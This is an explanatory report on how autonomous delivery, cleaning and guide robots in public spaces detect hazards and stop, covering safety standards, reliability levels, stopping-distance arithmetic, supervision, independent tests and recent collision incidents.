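# Fail-safe behaviour and human supervision of autonomous service robots in public spaces: what safety standards and laws require

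## What is an autonomous service robot, and what rules can apply to it?

An autonomous service robot is a machine that does useful work for people or equipment outside industrial production and finds its own way for most of that work. Such robots carry meals along pavements, scrub airport floors, patrol car parks, and show visitors around libraries and museums. Most of the people near them are there for other reasons and never agreed to work with a machine. Two safeguards are meant to protect these people. The robot should respond safely when something fails, usually by stopping (fail-safe behaviour), and a remote person should receive information from the robot and be able to step in (human-in-the-loop supervision).

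ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) last revised in 2021, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. A service robot is one that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), the yearbook of the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, explains that this definition excludes arms that a person steers from a distance and carts that follow markers on a warehouse floor, which are only "robotic devices". It also notes that "autonomous robot" is redundant, since a robot is autonomous by definition. The adjective is still useful on the street, where many machines drive themselves for most of a trip and depend on a person for the rest.

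ISO's 2012 vocabulary excluded industrial automation from its definition of a service robot. The 2021 edition dropped that exclusion, but the older boundary is still the more useful one for public spaces. Medical robots are now a separate category.

Müller and colleagues also separate consumer robots, which anyone can set up and use, from professional robots, which need a trained operator. Delivery robots and cleaning robots for public places are professional machines, but only their operators are trained, not the passers-by.

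### Three robots at work

A pavement robot is a service robot that travels where pedestrians walk; many American laws call the delivery kind a "personal delivery device". Serve Robotics, a San Francisco company, runs more than 2,000 of them in cities such as Los Angeles, Miami and Chicago. They are boxy, four-wheeled and electric, and they carry meals and groceries over short distances for Uber Eats, Grubhub and DoorDash, according to Reuters' *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides* (December 2026). In Britain, the food platform Deliveroo announced in October 2026 that it would start using robots from the American maker Coco Robotics at Canary Wharf in London, then expand to Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees, Nottingham and Trafford. Browning (2026), in *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*, describes the deal as a move from temporary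 trials to a long-term service. Starship Technologies used to serve more than 60 college campuses, but King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, reported in June that it would send that fleet of 1,200 robots to cities instead. City pavements lack the single landlord and fairly uniform population of young adults that a campus typically has.

London's Heathrow airport has 24 floor-cleaning robots (Heathrow, *Fleetwood Vac and Meryl Sweep*, 2026), which work indoors in an equally mixed crowd. According to *Cleaning goes high-tech* (Bates, 2026), they cover all the terminals. Each robot cleans up to 4,800 square metres a day using a digital map and runs for up to three hours before recharging. At Barcelona's airport, the cleaning contractor Optima runs its robots during the day, even in busy zones, and uses conventional scrubbers at night, when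 there are fewer passengers.

Guide robots in libraries are rarer and slower. The German library journal BuB (2020) described a trial in the city library of Ostfildern, where a robot named Care-O-bot accompanied readers to the shelf. It planned its route from a floor plan and its sensors and steered around obstacles as they appeared. *LG Electronics to Supply Library-Tailored CLOi Robots* (Park, 2023) describes a guide robot at Changwon Library in South Korea that lets people search for books by voice, which the maker intended for children and visitors with impaired sight. *Meet LiBot Go*, from PolyU Library at a Hong Kong university, describes a robot that roams a study floor and answers questions in Cantonese, Putonghua and English. It does not guide people, but it still moves among people who are reading, talking or looking at a screen.

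It is hard to say how many such machines exist. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts worldwide shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 (47%), followed by hospitality, mostly machines for guidance, information and telepresence, and then professional cleaning. The release gives no unit numbers for hospitality or cleaning, but the federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports sales of more than 42,000 hospitality robots and more than 25,000 cleaning robots in 2024, along with 3,128 for rescue and security.

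These figures are a minimum, because they come from a sample of suppliers (238 in the latest edition) and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. The sample changes every year, so the federation also warns against comparing editions. The headline total is a poor guide to the number of robots in public spaces, since the transport group includes robots that never leave a warehouse. Company figures help a little. Brain Corp (2026), whose software runs cleaning and other robots in shops and airports, reports more than 50,000 machines in use, with 5.3 million hours of autonomous operation in the first half of 2026.

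### Why a public space differs from a factory

A classic industrial robot stands inside a fence and stops if someone opens the gate. The people allowed through the gate know what the robot does. Safety there depends heavily on keeping people away from the robot while it moves.

A service robot in a public place has no fence around it, and its maker cannot control who comes near. The trade body's classification of transport robots therefore distinguishes between areas with and without "public traffic". According to Müller and colleagues, only trained people may cross the robot's path in areas without public traffic, so the supplier can count on them knowing how to behave around it. In areas with public traffic, the robot has to cope with people who lack this training. It must anticipate unsafe behaviour nearby and react, for instance by slowing down or stopping. Outdoors, it may also have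 to take part in street traffic. A robot that is adequate for a hospital's staff corridor can therefore be inadequate for its lobby.

The public also varies far more than a workforce. A small child may run at the robot, crouch in front of it or put a hand into a wheel. A blind pedestrian may not know it is there. A wheelchair user needs a certain width of pavement and often cannot drop off the kerb to get past a stopped machine, so a robot that stops to protect someone else can leave the wheelchair user stranded.

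Some people interfere with robots on purpose. Reuters mentions videos from several American cities of people kicking delivery robots or tipping them over. *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops on robots for public tasks, held in Brussels in October 2024, where participants brought up crowds and vandalism several times. Prototype demonstrations there also showed that people found quick movements unpredictable and trusted the robot less because of them. The videos and workshops are weak evidence of how often people interfere with robots, because videos spread when they are striking and half of the 40 workshop participants were civil servants. But they do show that makers can foresee such behaviour, and safety engineering has to deal with foreseeable misuse as well as proper use.

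Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, list several ways in which a robot with modern AI can injure someone by accident: its designers specified the goal badly, it fails to understand that an action is dangerous, or its hardware breaks. They add the "reality gap", the difference between the simulation in which developers train a system and the world in which it operates. These problems are hard to deal with on a pavement, because nobody can list in advance everything the robot will meet there.

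### The people around the robot

The maker designs and builds the robot and puts it on the market. The operating company picks the routes, charges and repairs the machines, and takes calls about problems such as a blocked doorway. Serve does both jobs. At Heathrow the jobs are separate. The airport introduced its cleaning robots with its facilities contractor, Mitie. The software in a cleaning robot may come from another firm. In the Deliveroo arrangement, Coco makes the robots and Deliveroo brings the customers and restaurants.

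These divisions matter because a legal duty falls on a particular party. A law that obliges only the maker to provide a remote stop does not necessarily require anyone to be available to use it. Rental makes the parties harder to tell apart. Under "robots as a service", the supplier keeps ownership of the hardware and the customer pays to use it. The International Federation of Robotics describes this as already the dominant business model in the United States. A supplier that owns, maintains and monitors its robots for years looks much more like an operator than a manufacturer that only sells them does.

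A remote supervisor watches a robot from a distance and can intervene. Reuters reports that Serve's supervisors monitor deliveries and step in when a robot meets a complicated obstacle or a safety problem. One person can also look after several machines, as Optima's operators do at Spanish airports. Companies have a financial reason to need fewer supervisors, and a Serve vice-president told Reuters that a robot that does more by itself is more profitable. In December 2026 Serve announced that a new AI model had cut human interventions by a third while raising speed in crowded surroundings by more than 50%. These are the company's own numbers, and they don't show whether the robots needed less help or supervisors missed cases where help was needed.

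Bystanders are everyone else within reach of the robot, including those who dislike it. They have no contract with the operator, have read no manual and usually do not know whom to call. Police, fire and ambulance crews are in a similar position but under more time pressure. They may have to stop a robot, move it off a road or out of a cordon, and find out who is responsible for it, without a login or training on that model.

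### Three layers of rules

Product-safety law governs whether a company may sell the robot. It applies mainly to the maker and covers the design, including how the machine stops, what happens if a sensor fails, and which instructions come with it. In the European Union the main text is the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027.

Traffic law and local law govern whether the robot may travel in a given place, at what speed, and with whose permission. They apply mainly to the operator. A robot can comply fully with product law and still have no right to travel on a street, as van der Schoor and colleagues show for Belgium. The national road code required every moving vehicle to have a driver, which excluded driverless machines. A royal decree of March 2018 then allowed the transport minister to grant temporary exemptions for pilot projects, but van der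 Schoor and colleagues complain that permission too often depends on individual decisions with an uncertain outcome. Traffic law usually doesn't apply inside an airport terminal or a library. There, the owner of the building decides whether the robot may run, under the general duty to keep staff and visitors safe.

Technical standards make up the remaining layer. Committees of manufacturers, test laboratories, researchers and officials write them, under bodies such as ISO, and they contain the detail that statutes leave out, such as how quickly a machine must stop or how reliable its person detection must be. Nobody has to follow a standard merely because it exists. It gains legal effect in one of several ways:

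- In the European Union, the European Commission can cite a European standard in the Official Journal, the Union's legal gazette. It is then a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities must accept that the product meets the legal requirements which the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A maker may still choose a different design, but then has to demonstrate without that help that the design is safe enough.
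- A legislature or a regulator can write a standard into its rules by name, which makes it compulsory.
- A city can make compliance a condition of a permit, and an airport can put it into a contract.
- After an accident, a court may compare what the maker did with what the standard recommended when it decides whether the maker took reasonable care.

Researchers disagree about how well the layers fit together. Perlo and colleagues argue that rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not cover all the risks of AI-driven robots, and they see industry-led standards as a way to provide clarity until slower legislation arrives. Van der Schoor and colleagues are less confident in existing standards. They find both the European machinery rules and the ISO standards vague about public places, and say that topics such as crowding and misbehaviour are missing. Both views can be right, because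 a standards committee can act faster than a parliament and still publish a text that predates the robots now in use on pavements.

### How a risk assessment works

All three layers rely on risk assessment. European machinery law requires the maker to carry one out, standards set out how to do it, and a city can ask to see the result before it allows a robot on its streets. The assessor first defines the limits of the machine: where it will run, how fast, and who will be near it, including people who misuse it in foreseeable ways. The assessor then lists the hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and estimates how severe the injury from each could be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs and whether a person could get out of the way. If the risk is too high, the maker adds a measure to reduce it and estimates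 again.

A 40-kilogram delivery robot that hits a toddler at 1.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 45 joules (half the mass times the square of the speed). At half that speed it has about 11 joules, so a lower speed limit near people makes a collision less severe. Rounded edges and a lighter body also help. Protective devices come next, such as a sensor that detects the child and triggers a protective stop, which is a stop that the robot initiates itself. Warnings and instructions come last because they remove no hazard and only work on people who read them. They are important in a factory, but on a pavement they reach hardly anyone except the operator's staff, so safety there has to depend almost entirely on design and protective devices.

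The protective stop is now a safety function, meaning that its failure would raise the risk of harm. The assessor therefore has to repeat the risk assessment and consider what happens if the sensor fails or the brake does not engage. The greater the risk the stop controls, the more reliable it has to be. The same test applies to a remote supervisor whom the maker counts as a safety measure, because that person may be watching another robot or the connection may have dropped.

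## How does a robot detect danger and stop?

In a protective stop, a sensor detects a person or object, a controller evaluates the signal, and the motors and brakes bring the robot to rest. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps detection, evaluation and reaction. Together they form the safety chain, and a failure in any of them can prevent the robot from stopping.

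### From the sensor to the brake

Many wheeled robots detect obstacles with a safety laser scanner. SICK's *outdoorScan3* (2023), the German sensor maker's manual for an outdoor model, explains how one works. A rotating mirror sends short pulses of infrared light across a horizontal fan of up to 275 degrees. The scanner times each pulse's return to calculate the distance to whatever reflected it. The installer defines a protective field, an area in front of the robot, and the scanner switches off its safety output as soon as it detects an object there. A longer warning field, up to 40 metres, can set off a light or a sound, but SICK forbids using it for safety.

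A safety controller, a computer designed so that its own faults also lead to a stop, reads the scanner's output and orders the robot to stop. The motors or brakes then carry out the order, which accounts for most of the delay. Ding and colleagues broke down this delay in a factory cell where a humanoid robot moved small cubes and a light curtain (a row of light beams) guarded the open side. The curtain took 11 milliseconds. Passing the order through the controller and over a radio link to the robot brought the total to 65 to 120 milliseconds when the link worked normally. The robot then took another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop.

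### Protective stops, emergency stops and stop categories

The robot triggers a protective stop itself, while a person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a button on the machine or sending a remote command. Machinery standards treat the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, so a maker cannot use the button to justify a weak sensor. This makes sense on a pavement, because an emergency stop only works if somebody notices the danger, knows where the button is and reaches it in time, and a passer-by who has never seen the machine may do none of these.

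The electrical standard for machines, EN 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to motor power:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once. The robot coasts to a halt or a mechanical brake grips. No software has to work during the stop, but an abrupt halt can tip a tall robot or throw its load.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to brake under control and then cuts the power. The stop is smoother, but the motor controller has to keep working until the robot is at rest.
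- **Category 2** brakes under control and leaves the power on. The robot can hold its position on a slope and move off again quickly, which suits a short wait for a pedestrian. But its motors are still live, so the safety chain has to keep checking that it really is standing still.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because the power has to be off at the end of it.

In the Siemens cell, every stop locked the system until an operator had cleared the area and confirmed the restart by hand. A delivery robot could hardly work like that, because somebody would have to reset it every time a pedestrian stepped in front of it. Its maker therefore has to decide in the risk assessment which stops the robot may end by itself once its path is clear, and which require a person to restart it. An emergency stop requires a person, because the robot cannot determine why someone pressed the button.

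### How reliable the stop has to be

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, grades how reliably a safety function works using performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives the probability of a dangerous failure per hour for each level. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anybody, and it can go unnoticed until a person is in the way.

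These small probabilities add up over the hours that a fleet works. The last column of the table multiplies each range by the 5.3 million hours that Brain Corp reports for half a year, only to show the scale. It is not an estimate of how Brain Corp's machines perform.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected in 5.3 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 53 to 530 |
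| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 16 to 53 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 5 to 16 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0.5 to 5 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.05 to 0.5 |

The level that a function needs depends on three factors in the risk assessment: whether the injury would heal, whether people are often in the danger zone (for example more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether they could still avoid the accident. On a busy pavement the last two are usually unfavourable, so the level depends on the severity of the injury. The standard's decision tree leads to level c if the injury would heal and to level e if it would not. A lighter, slower robot that can only bruise people therefore faces much less demanding requirements for its stop function than a heavy one that can break a hip.

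To reach a given level, designers choose good components, duplicate them and add self-tests. The standard groups designs into categories (B and 1 to 4, unrelated to the stop categories above). In categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds regular self-tests, but a fault between two tests can still disable it. In category 3, the function still works after any single fault, and in category 4 it also keeps working when undetected faults accumulate.

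Duplication and self-tests belong together, as power switches show. If two switches are wired in series in the motor circuit, either can cut the power, so the robot still stops when one sticks in the closed position. The controller also checks the position of both switches, detects the mismatch and blocks the restart. Without this check, nobody would notice the first failure, and after a second the robot could no longer stop.

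Duplication helps less if one cause can disable both copies. In the Siemens example, the calculation conservatively assumes that a tenth of dangerous failures affect both channels at once. Using different technologies in the two channels reduces that risk. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes feeding lidar (laser distance measurement) and camera data into one safety controller that compares them. It advises against one method of finding pedestrians in the lidar data because the algorithm was too similar to the one that processed the camera images, so both could make the same mistake.

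The failure rate of a safety chain is the sum of its parts' failure rates. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which detection contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the controller 5.0 and the two power switches 1.5. The total of about 7.4 easily meets level e. SICK's outdoor scanner reaches level d, so a chain that relies on it alone for detection cannot exceed level d, however good the controller and brakes are.

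### A covered sensor, frozen software and a dead battery

In fail-safe electronics, the sensor has to keep sending a signal that allows the robot to move. The robot stops when that signal ends, whether because the sensor has detected a person or because of a broken cable, a failed sensor or an internal error.

If mud or a sticker covers the sensor, this principle is not enough, because the sensor is still running. The scanner therefore continuously measures dirt on its optical cover and switches its outputs off when the cover becomes too dirty. It also switches them off if it has detected nothing for a long time, since somebody may have tampered with it. In wide open spaces there may really be nothing in range, so SICK lets the installer disable this second check, but then somebody has to make sure regularly that nothing sits directly in front of the scanner. A robot crossing an empty square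 could need the check disabled, even though anyone there could put a bag over the scanner.

Weather causes needless stops too. SICK gives limits for rain, snow and fog within which the scanner should be available about 99% of the time. It also says that ice, condensation, spray, leaves and insects can stop a machine when nobody is near it. These stops are safe failures in the engineering sense, but they can still leave a robot in the way.

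**Frozen software** can be more dangerous, because a motor may keep following the last command it received. The usual remedy is a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine if a regular signal fails to arrive. Ding and colleagues tested one by interrupting the signal in four ways, which were switching off the radio access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging a network cable and halting the safety controller. They ran three trials of each, and the robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve. Twelve trials are far too few to establish a failure rate, but the watchdog worked for all four causes of signal loss. The watchdog has to run on hardware that keeps working if the main computer fails.

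**A dead battery** cannot power the motors for controlled braking, so many machines have brakes that an electric current holds open and a spring closes when the current stops. The power supply also has to bridge very short interruptions (20 milliseconds in SICK's instructions), or each one would stop the robot. A low battery is easier to handle because the robot can detect it in advance and still has energy to choose where to stop.

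All these responses rely on a robot being safe without power. This is true of most wheeled robots on level ground, but not of a robot that must balance on legs or one that stops on a road crossing.

### How far ahead the sensor has to reach

A robot cannot stop instantly, so its sensor has to detect a person some distance away. That distance has three components:

distance = v·t + v²/(2a) + w·(t + v/a)

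Here v is the robot's speed, t the reaction time before the brakes act, a the braking deceleration and w the speed of a person walking towards the robot. The first term is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, the second is the braking distance, and the third is how far the person walks during the whole stop.

The example values are a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning protective devices, sets that speed for a walking person.

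| Robot speed | Before braking | Braking | Person's approach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 0.50 m | 0.69 m | 1.81 m | 3.0 m |
| 15 km/h | 1.25 m | 4.34 m | 3.81 m | 9.4 m |

In the second row, the robot is 2.5 times as fast and needs more than three times the distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 6 km/h, the person covers more of the gap than the robot does.

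SICK's outdoor scanner has a protective field of at most 4.0 metres. With these inputs, that is enough for a robot travelling at 6 km/h, and the limit is about 7.7 km/h. A robot at 15 km/h would need more than twice that range, which is also slightly more than the 9-metre maximum that SICK's brochure *Safety beyond limits* (2021) gives for the company's indoor scanners. If the required field is longer than the scanner's range, SICK instructs users to reduce the speed and calculate again, so the scanner's range limits the robot's speed fairly directly.

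SICK's own method for vehicles leaves out the person's approach because it assumes that the person recognises the danger and stands still. On that assumption, the 15 km/h robot needs 5.6 metres, still more than the outdoor scanner's field, and the 6 km/h robot needs only 1.2 metres. Trained warehouse workers may well stand still, but a pedestrian looking at a phone may not. With the person's approach included, a child running towards the 6 km/h robot at 3 m/s would raise the distance it needs from 3.0 to 4.6 metres.

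Real installations also need margins. SICK adds 15 centimetres to the field for a vehicle with little ground clearance, because the scanner detects the leg and the foot sticks out in front of it. It adds another 35 centimetres if there is a retroreflector nearby, and these are common on streets, for example on road signs and bicycles. Together, the two margins reduce the permissible speed from 7.7 to about 6.9 km/h. Slippery ground has a larger effect. If ice halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the 6 km/h robot needs a 5.0-metre field and would have to slow to about 4.9 km/h for the 4-metre field to be enough. In heavy fog, SICK recommends a field no longer than 2 metres, which would allow about 4 km/h on dry ground.

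A longer detection range does not help when a person steps out of a doorway one metre ahead. With the same inputs, the robot would be certain to stop in time only at about 1.5 km/h. Few operators would accept that speed along a whole street, so even a robot that stops reliably still needs a light body and rounded edges.

The scanner can store several fields, and the robot selects one according to its speed, since a single fixed field would be too long for a slow robot in a crowd and too short for a fast one. The selection has to reach the scanner through a safety-related signal, because a robot moving fast with the field meant for slow travel has no effective protection.

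### Why learned navigation stays outside the chain

Steering around a pushchair is much harder than stopping in front of it. Many robots use machine learning for navigation, and some developers are turning to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into motion. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which one part of the network encodes the images, a large language model combines them with the instruction, and a last part produces the movement commands.

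Such a network can cope with objects and requests that nobody programmed, but it makes a poor safety device. Large models take time to compute an answer, and at 6 km/h a robot travels another 17 centimetres before it starts braking for every extra tenth of a second. Many models also produce a sequence of movements from one set of images. If the sequence lasts half a second and the robot completes it before processing a new image, it travels 0.8 metres on old information. Li and colleagues add that errors can build up from step to step, and that people can attack the model through its inputs, for example with a printed pattern that misleads the image encoder. Anybody could put up such a pattern as a sticker on a pavement.

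A deeper problem is that nobody knows how to calculate a performance level for a network like this. The calculation for a switch or a scanner starts from data on how often components break. A neural network does not wear out but fails in situations that differ from its training data, and it can fail the same way every time. One could try to measure the failure rate by testing, but showing with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, the weakest requirement for level d, would take about three million hours without one. Strictly, the testing would have to start again each time the network was retrained.

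Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, point out that AI perception is probabilistic, while industrial standards require deterministic behaviour. They try to narrow the gap by running perception, computation and control in parallel on two inexpensive processor boards, aiming for category 3 and level d. Their prototype only partly resolves the conflict, because duplicate hardware deals well with a failed board but doesn't help when both copies of the software overlook a child.

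The common solution is to let the learned system drive and a simpler, independent system stop it. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies this to a four-wheeled inspection robot in a nuclear setting. Ordinary navigation software steers the robot, while a separate program with explicit rules monitors the distance readings and stops it when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. This program is simple enough for a tool to check all its possible behaviours, and Benjumea and colleagues formally verified that it meets the stopping requirement. They then tested the whole robot in simulation and in the laboratory.

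The proof covers the decision to stop, but not the processing of sensor data, the communication between programs or the brakes. Formal verification can establish that a robot obeys its rule, but someone still has to choose a suitable rule, and 5 centimetres is much too short for a pavement. With the illustrative reaction time and deceleration used above, a robot that begins to react at that distance will avoid a stationary obstacle only if it is moving slower than about 0.15 m/s, or half a kilometre per hour.

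*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a similar split. A high-performance controller uses cameras, while a safe controller and its safety monitor use only lidar. They use lidar because it measures distance directly, certified models exist, and its data can be interpreted without a neural network, whereas lighting and perspective distort camera images. However, the safe side loses detail because it reduces its surroundings to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side.

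The safety chain is separate only if it has its own route from sensor to brake. Ding and colleagues gave their robot an additional stop based on its on-board lidar, but left it out of their safety argument because they had not established its failure rate or its independence. British regulators took a similar position at a workshop in September 2024. According to *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), the evidence for an autonomous robot should include tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent.

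Independence also has a commercial advantage, because a company can update its navigation model without proving the stop function again, provided that the safety chain enforces the maximum speed. If the navigation software alone sets the speed, an update can make an unchanged safety chain inadequate. Serve, for example, reports a speed gain for its new model, and at 1.5 times the speed, the braking distance is 2.25 times as long.

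### What a camera gains and loses

Unlike a safety scanner, a camera system that uses learned perception to detect people has no guaranteed minimum detectable object size, no calculated failure rate, and often no built-in test that can tell an empty pavement from a covered lens. The distances it gives may also be estimates.

The scanner also has serious gaps. It monitors one thin horizontal plane, so it misses anything that overhangs that plane. SICK says the plane should be no more than 20 centimetres above the ground on a vehicle, so that the scanner also detects people who are lying down. The scanner cannot detect transparent objects, and at a resolution of 7 centimetres, which is fine enough to detect a leg, it may miss a walking stick. SICK intends the outdoor model for industrial areas that are closed to the public and entered only by briefed adults. A maker who wants to use it on a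 pavement has to assess the difference and revalidate the safety function.

A performance level therefore grades only how reliably the chain does what its designers specified. A chain at level d can still fail to stop the robot for a cane if the specification covers only legs. A camera may well prevent accidents that a scanner would allow, which is a good reason to use both. The camera can then slow the robot or stop it early, as long as it cannot cancel a stop that the scanner has triggered.

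### Tests on three robots in public places

Independent tests of complete service robots are rare. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) describes one of the few, a German project that ran from 2023 to 2025. A panel of roboticists, psychologists, business economists and safety experts from the accident insurers' institute examined three robots, first under controlled conditions and then in public.

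The library robot, a 1.2-metre humanoid called Pepper, recommended books in the Duisburg city library. Its evaluation showed almost nothing about safety because it stayed attached to its charging station the whole time, so the panel saw little risk of a collision and ran no complex safety tests. The robot's problems were with conversation, where it misunderstood requests, partly because of noise and an unstable network. It reached 43% on the panel's dialogue score, based on a single visit.

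The panel learned far more from the park robot, an approximately waist-high machine made by the German company Angsa that collects cigarette butts and bottle caps from lawns. It had a bumper that reacts to contact and a depth camera, which records the distance of each point as well as its colour. Only the bumper was part of a safety function, but the panel also tested the camera as if it were part of one, to find out what a camera-based safety function would have to cope with.

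Existing test pieces mostly represent adults at work, so the panel made its own. A cylinder on a tapering base, one metre high in total, represented a five-year-old child, and a thicker cylinder half a metre high represented the same child squatting. A pole 2 centimetres thick represented a hiking pole, since a robot that knocks one away can make its owner fall. The panel covered these pieces in denim or in a dark cloth that reflects little light. The last piece was a chrome pipe 1.1 centimetres thick, the leg of a charcoal grill. A robot might push the grill over and scatter embers.

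The camera detected the objects in most attempts but missed the grill leg. The published results include no detection rates, so it is unclear how often the camera missed the child or the pole. Even a good detection rate would not have made it a safety device, because nobody had established how often it fails. Thin, shiny metal like the grill leg is hard for every technology to detect, even a safety laser scanner.

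This left the bumper as the protection against collisions, so the panel drove the robot at 0.3 m/s into instruments that yield like human tissue and recorded the force. The emergency stop button also worked at once. In a separate assessment of the robot's behaviour around people, the panel noticed that it sometimes turned so quickly that those nearby had to step out of its way. A protective field in front of a robot does not cover the hazard from such turns.

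The third robot, an Adlatus sweeping machine, cleaned a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station. It had a certified laser scanner and passed every safety test, stopping in time for the standard black test cylinder, at the edge of a staircase, and when someone pressed the emergency stop. The panel did not calculate the reliability of any of these functions. It ran the tests in a closed-off area and did not repeat them in public operation because the robots had not changed, even though they were now working around the public.

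The panel's most worrying result came when a person drove the park robot by remote control. It went faster than its autonomous target speed of 0.3 m/s, and the impact exceeded the acceptable force. The bumper was the same in both modes, but the speed limit that made it adequate applied only in autonomous mode.

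## When is stopping not enough?

The safety chain protects a person the robot is about to hit, but not someone who runs into a robot that has stopped in the wrong place. It also may not help if the robot starts moving again too soon. The press reported accidents of both kinds in 2025 and 2026, although some details are only alleged.

### Collisions and damage in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented accident happened in Tallinn on the evening of 26 October 2026, when a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply, causing several standing passengers to fall, but the bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road. Starship had built the robot, which carried the branding of the delivery platform Bolt. The transport company put the number of injured passengers at up to nine, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between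 bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Most of the injuries were probably slight, because nobody accepted the driver's offer to call an ambulance, though one passenger later filed a complaint about their health.

All of the injured people were inside the bus, so no protective field could have covered them. The robot had earlier misread the traffic light. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Starship's chief operating officer blamed darkness, an illuminated billboard behind the lights, pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from the robot's position, and a light sensor that had not worked properly. Normally, navigation software outside the safety chain reads traffic lights, so even a perfectly reliable stop function would not have corrected the mistake.

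Starship called such accidents rare. dpa's *Estland* (2026) reports the company's figures of 11 million deliveries and 24 million kilometres in seven countries, and more than 4,000 successful passes over this crossing. The last figure offers limited reassurance, because a pedestrian who used the crossing twice a day would reach 4,000 in five and a half years, and it is unclear whether Starship would count a crossing on red as successful if no vehicle was near.

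The two companies disagree about what happened next. The transport company said that the robot drove away before the police arrived. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, Starship replied that the robot had contacted the back office, whose staff moved it off the road to the kerb, and that it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes. El Cronista places the ten minutes before the call for help, which would mean that the robot spent them on the roadway. Estonian rules require the operator to make sure after an accident that the robot stops and poses no further danger. A robot that drives to the kerb and waits there could satisfy that duty, but a witness may think it is leaving the scene.

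A 32-year-old cyclist in Jersey City says that a delivery robot suddenly cut in front of him on 22 October 2025. He went over the handlebars and alleges a concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot's maker, Avride, has confirmed the collision but will not discuss it because of the legal proceedings. The case received wide coverage only in May 2026, when the cyclist announced a lawsuit. *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report that draws on NBC and the local site NJ.com, notes that Avride's website promised the robot would stop at once for unexpected objects and never collide with a person.

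Even a robot that met the first half of that promise could have caused this accident. The machine can travel at 8 km/h. With the reaction time and deceleration used in the previous section, it needs 1.4 seconds and 1.9 metres to stop, and in that time a cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers almost 8 metres. If the robot is already crossing the cyclist's path when it brakes, it stops in the cyclist's way.

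The third injury case is a lawsuit against Starship by a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. Cortright (2026) reported it in July in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*. Gazeta.Ru's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* (2026) retells the New York Post's account. The woman says a robot ahead of her suddenly turned round, knocked her down, and moved towards her again as she lay on the asphalt. Police noted that she looked injured and had a cut about 10 centimetres long on her left arm. She later alleged more serious injuries, including a fractured spine. The police note is evidence of an injury, but the account of the robot's movements is so far her allegation.

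All three accounts include a complaint about what the robot did after the collision. In Jersey City, bystanders reportedly blocked the robot with their legs because it was trying to leave to complete its delivery. There is a good case for treating a collision like an emergency stop, so that only a person can release the robot, because its sensors may not detect someone lying beside it. But the Tallinn robot was standing on a road and had to get off it quickly. A remote supervisor can judge whether to move the robot only if its cameras still work and show the area around its wheels.

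Other incidents damaged only property. In March 2026 a Serve robot drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago. ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란* traces the story to a social media video and a report by 404 Media. Serve told 404 Media that nobody was hurt and that it was reviewing the cause. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* reports that a Coco robot hit another Chicago shelter and that both companies paid for the repairs, but it is a weaker source because it contradicts itself on the dates. Laser scanners are known to have trouble detecting glass, but neither report establishes whether this contributed to the crashes.

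ZDNet Korea also mentions a Coco robot that stopped on a railway line in Miami in January 2026 and was destroyed by a train. The report gives no reason for the stop. A stationary robot with its brakes on would count as safe in a factory.

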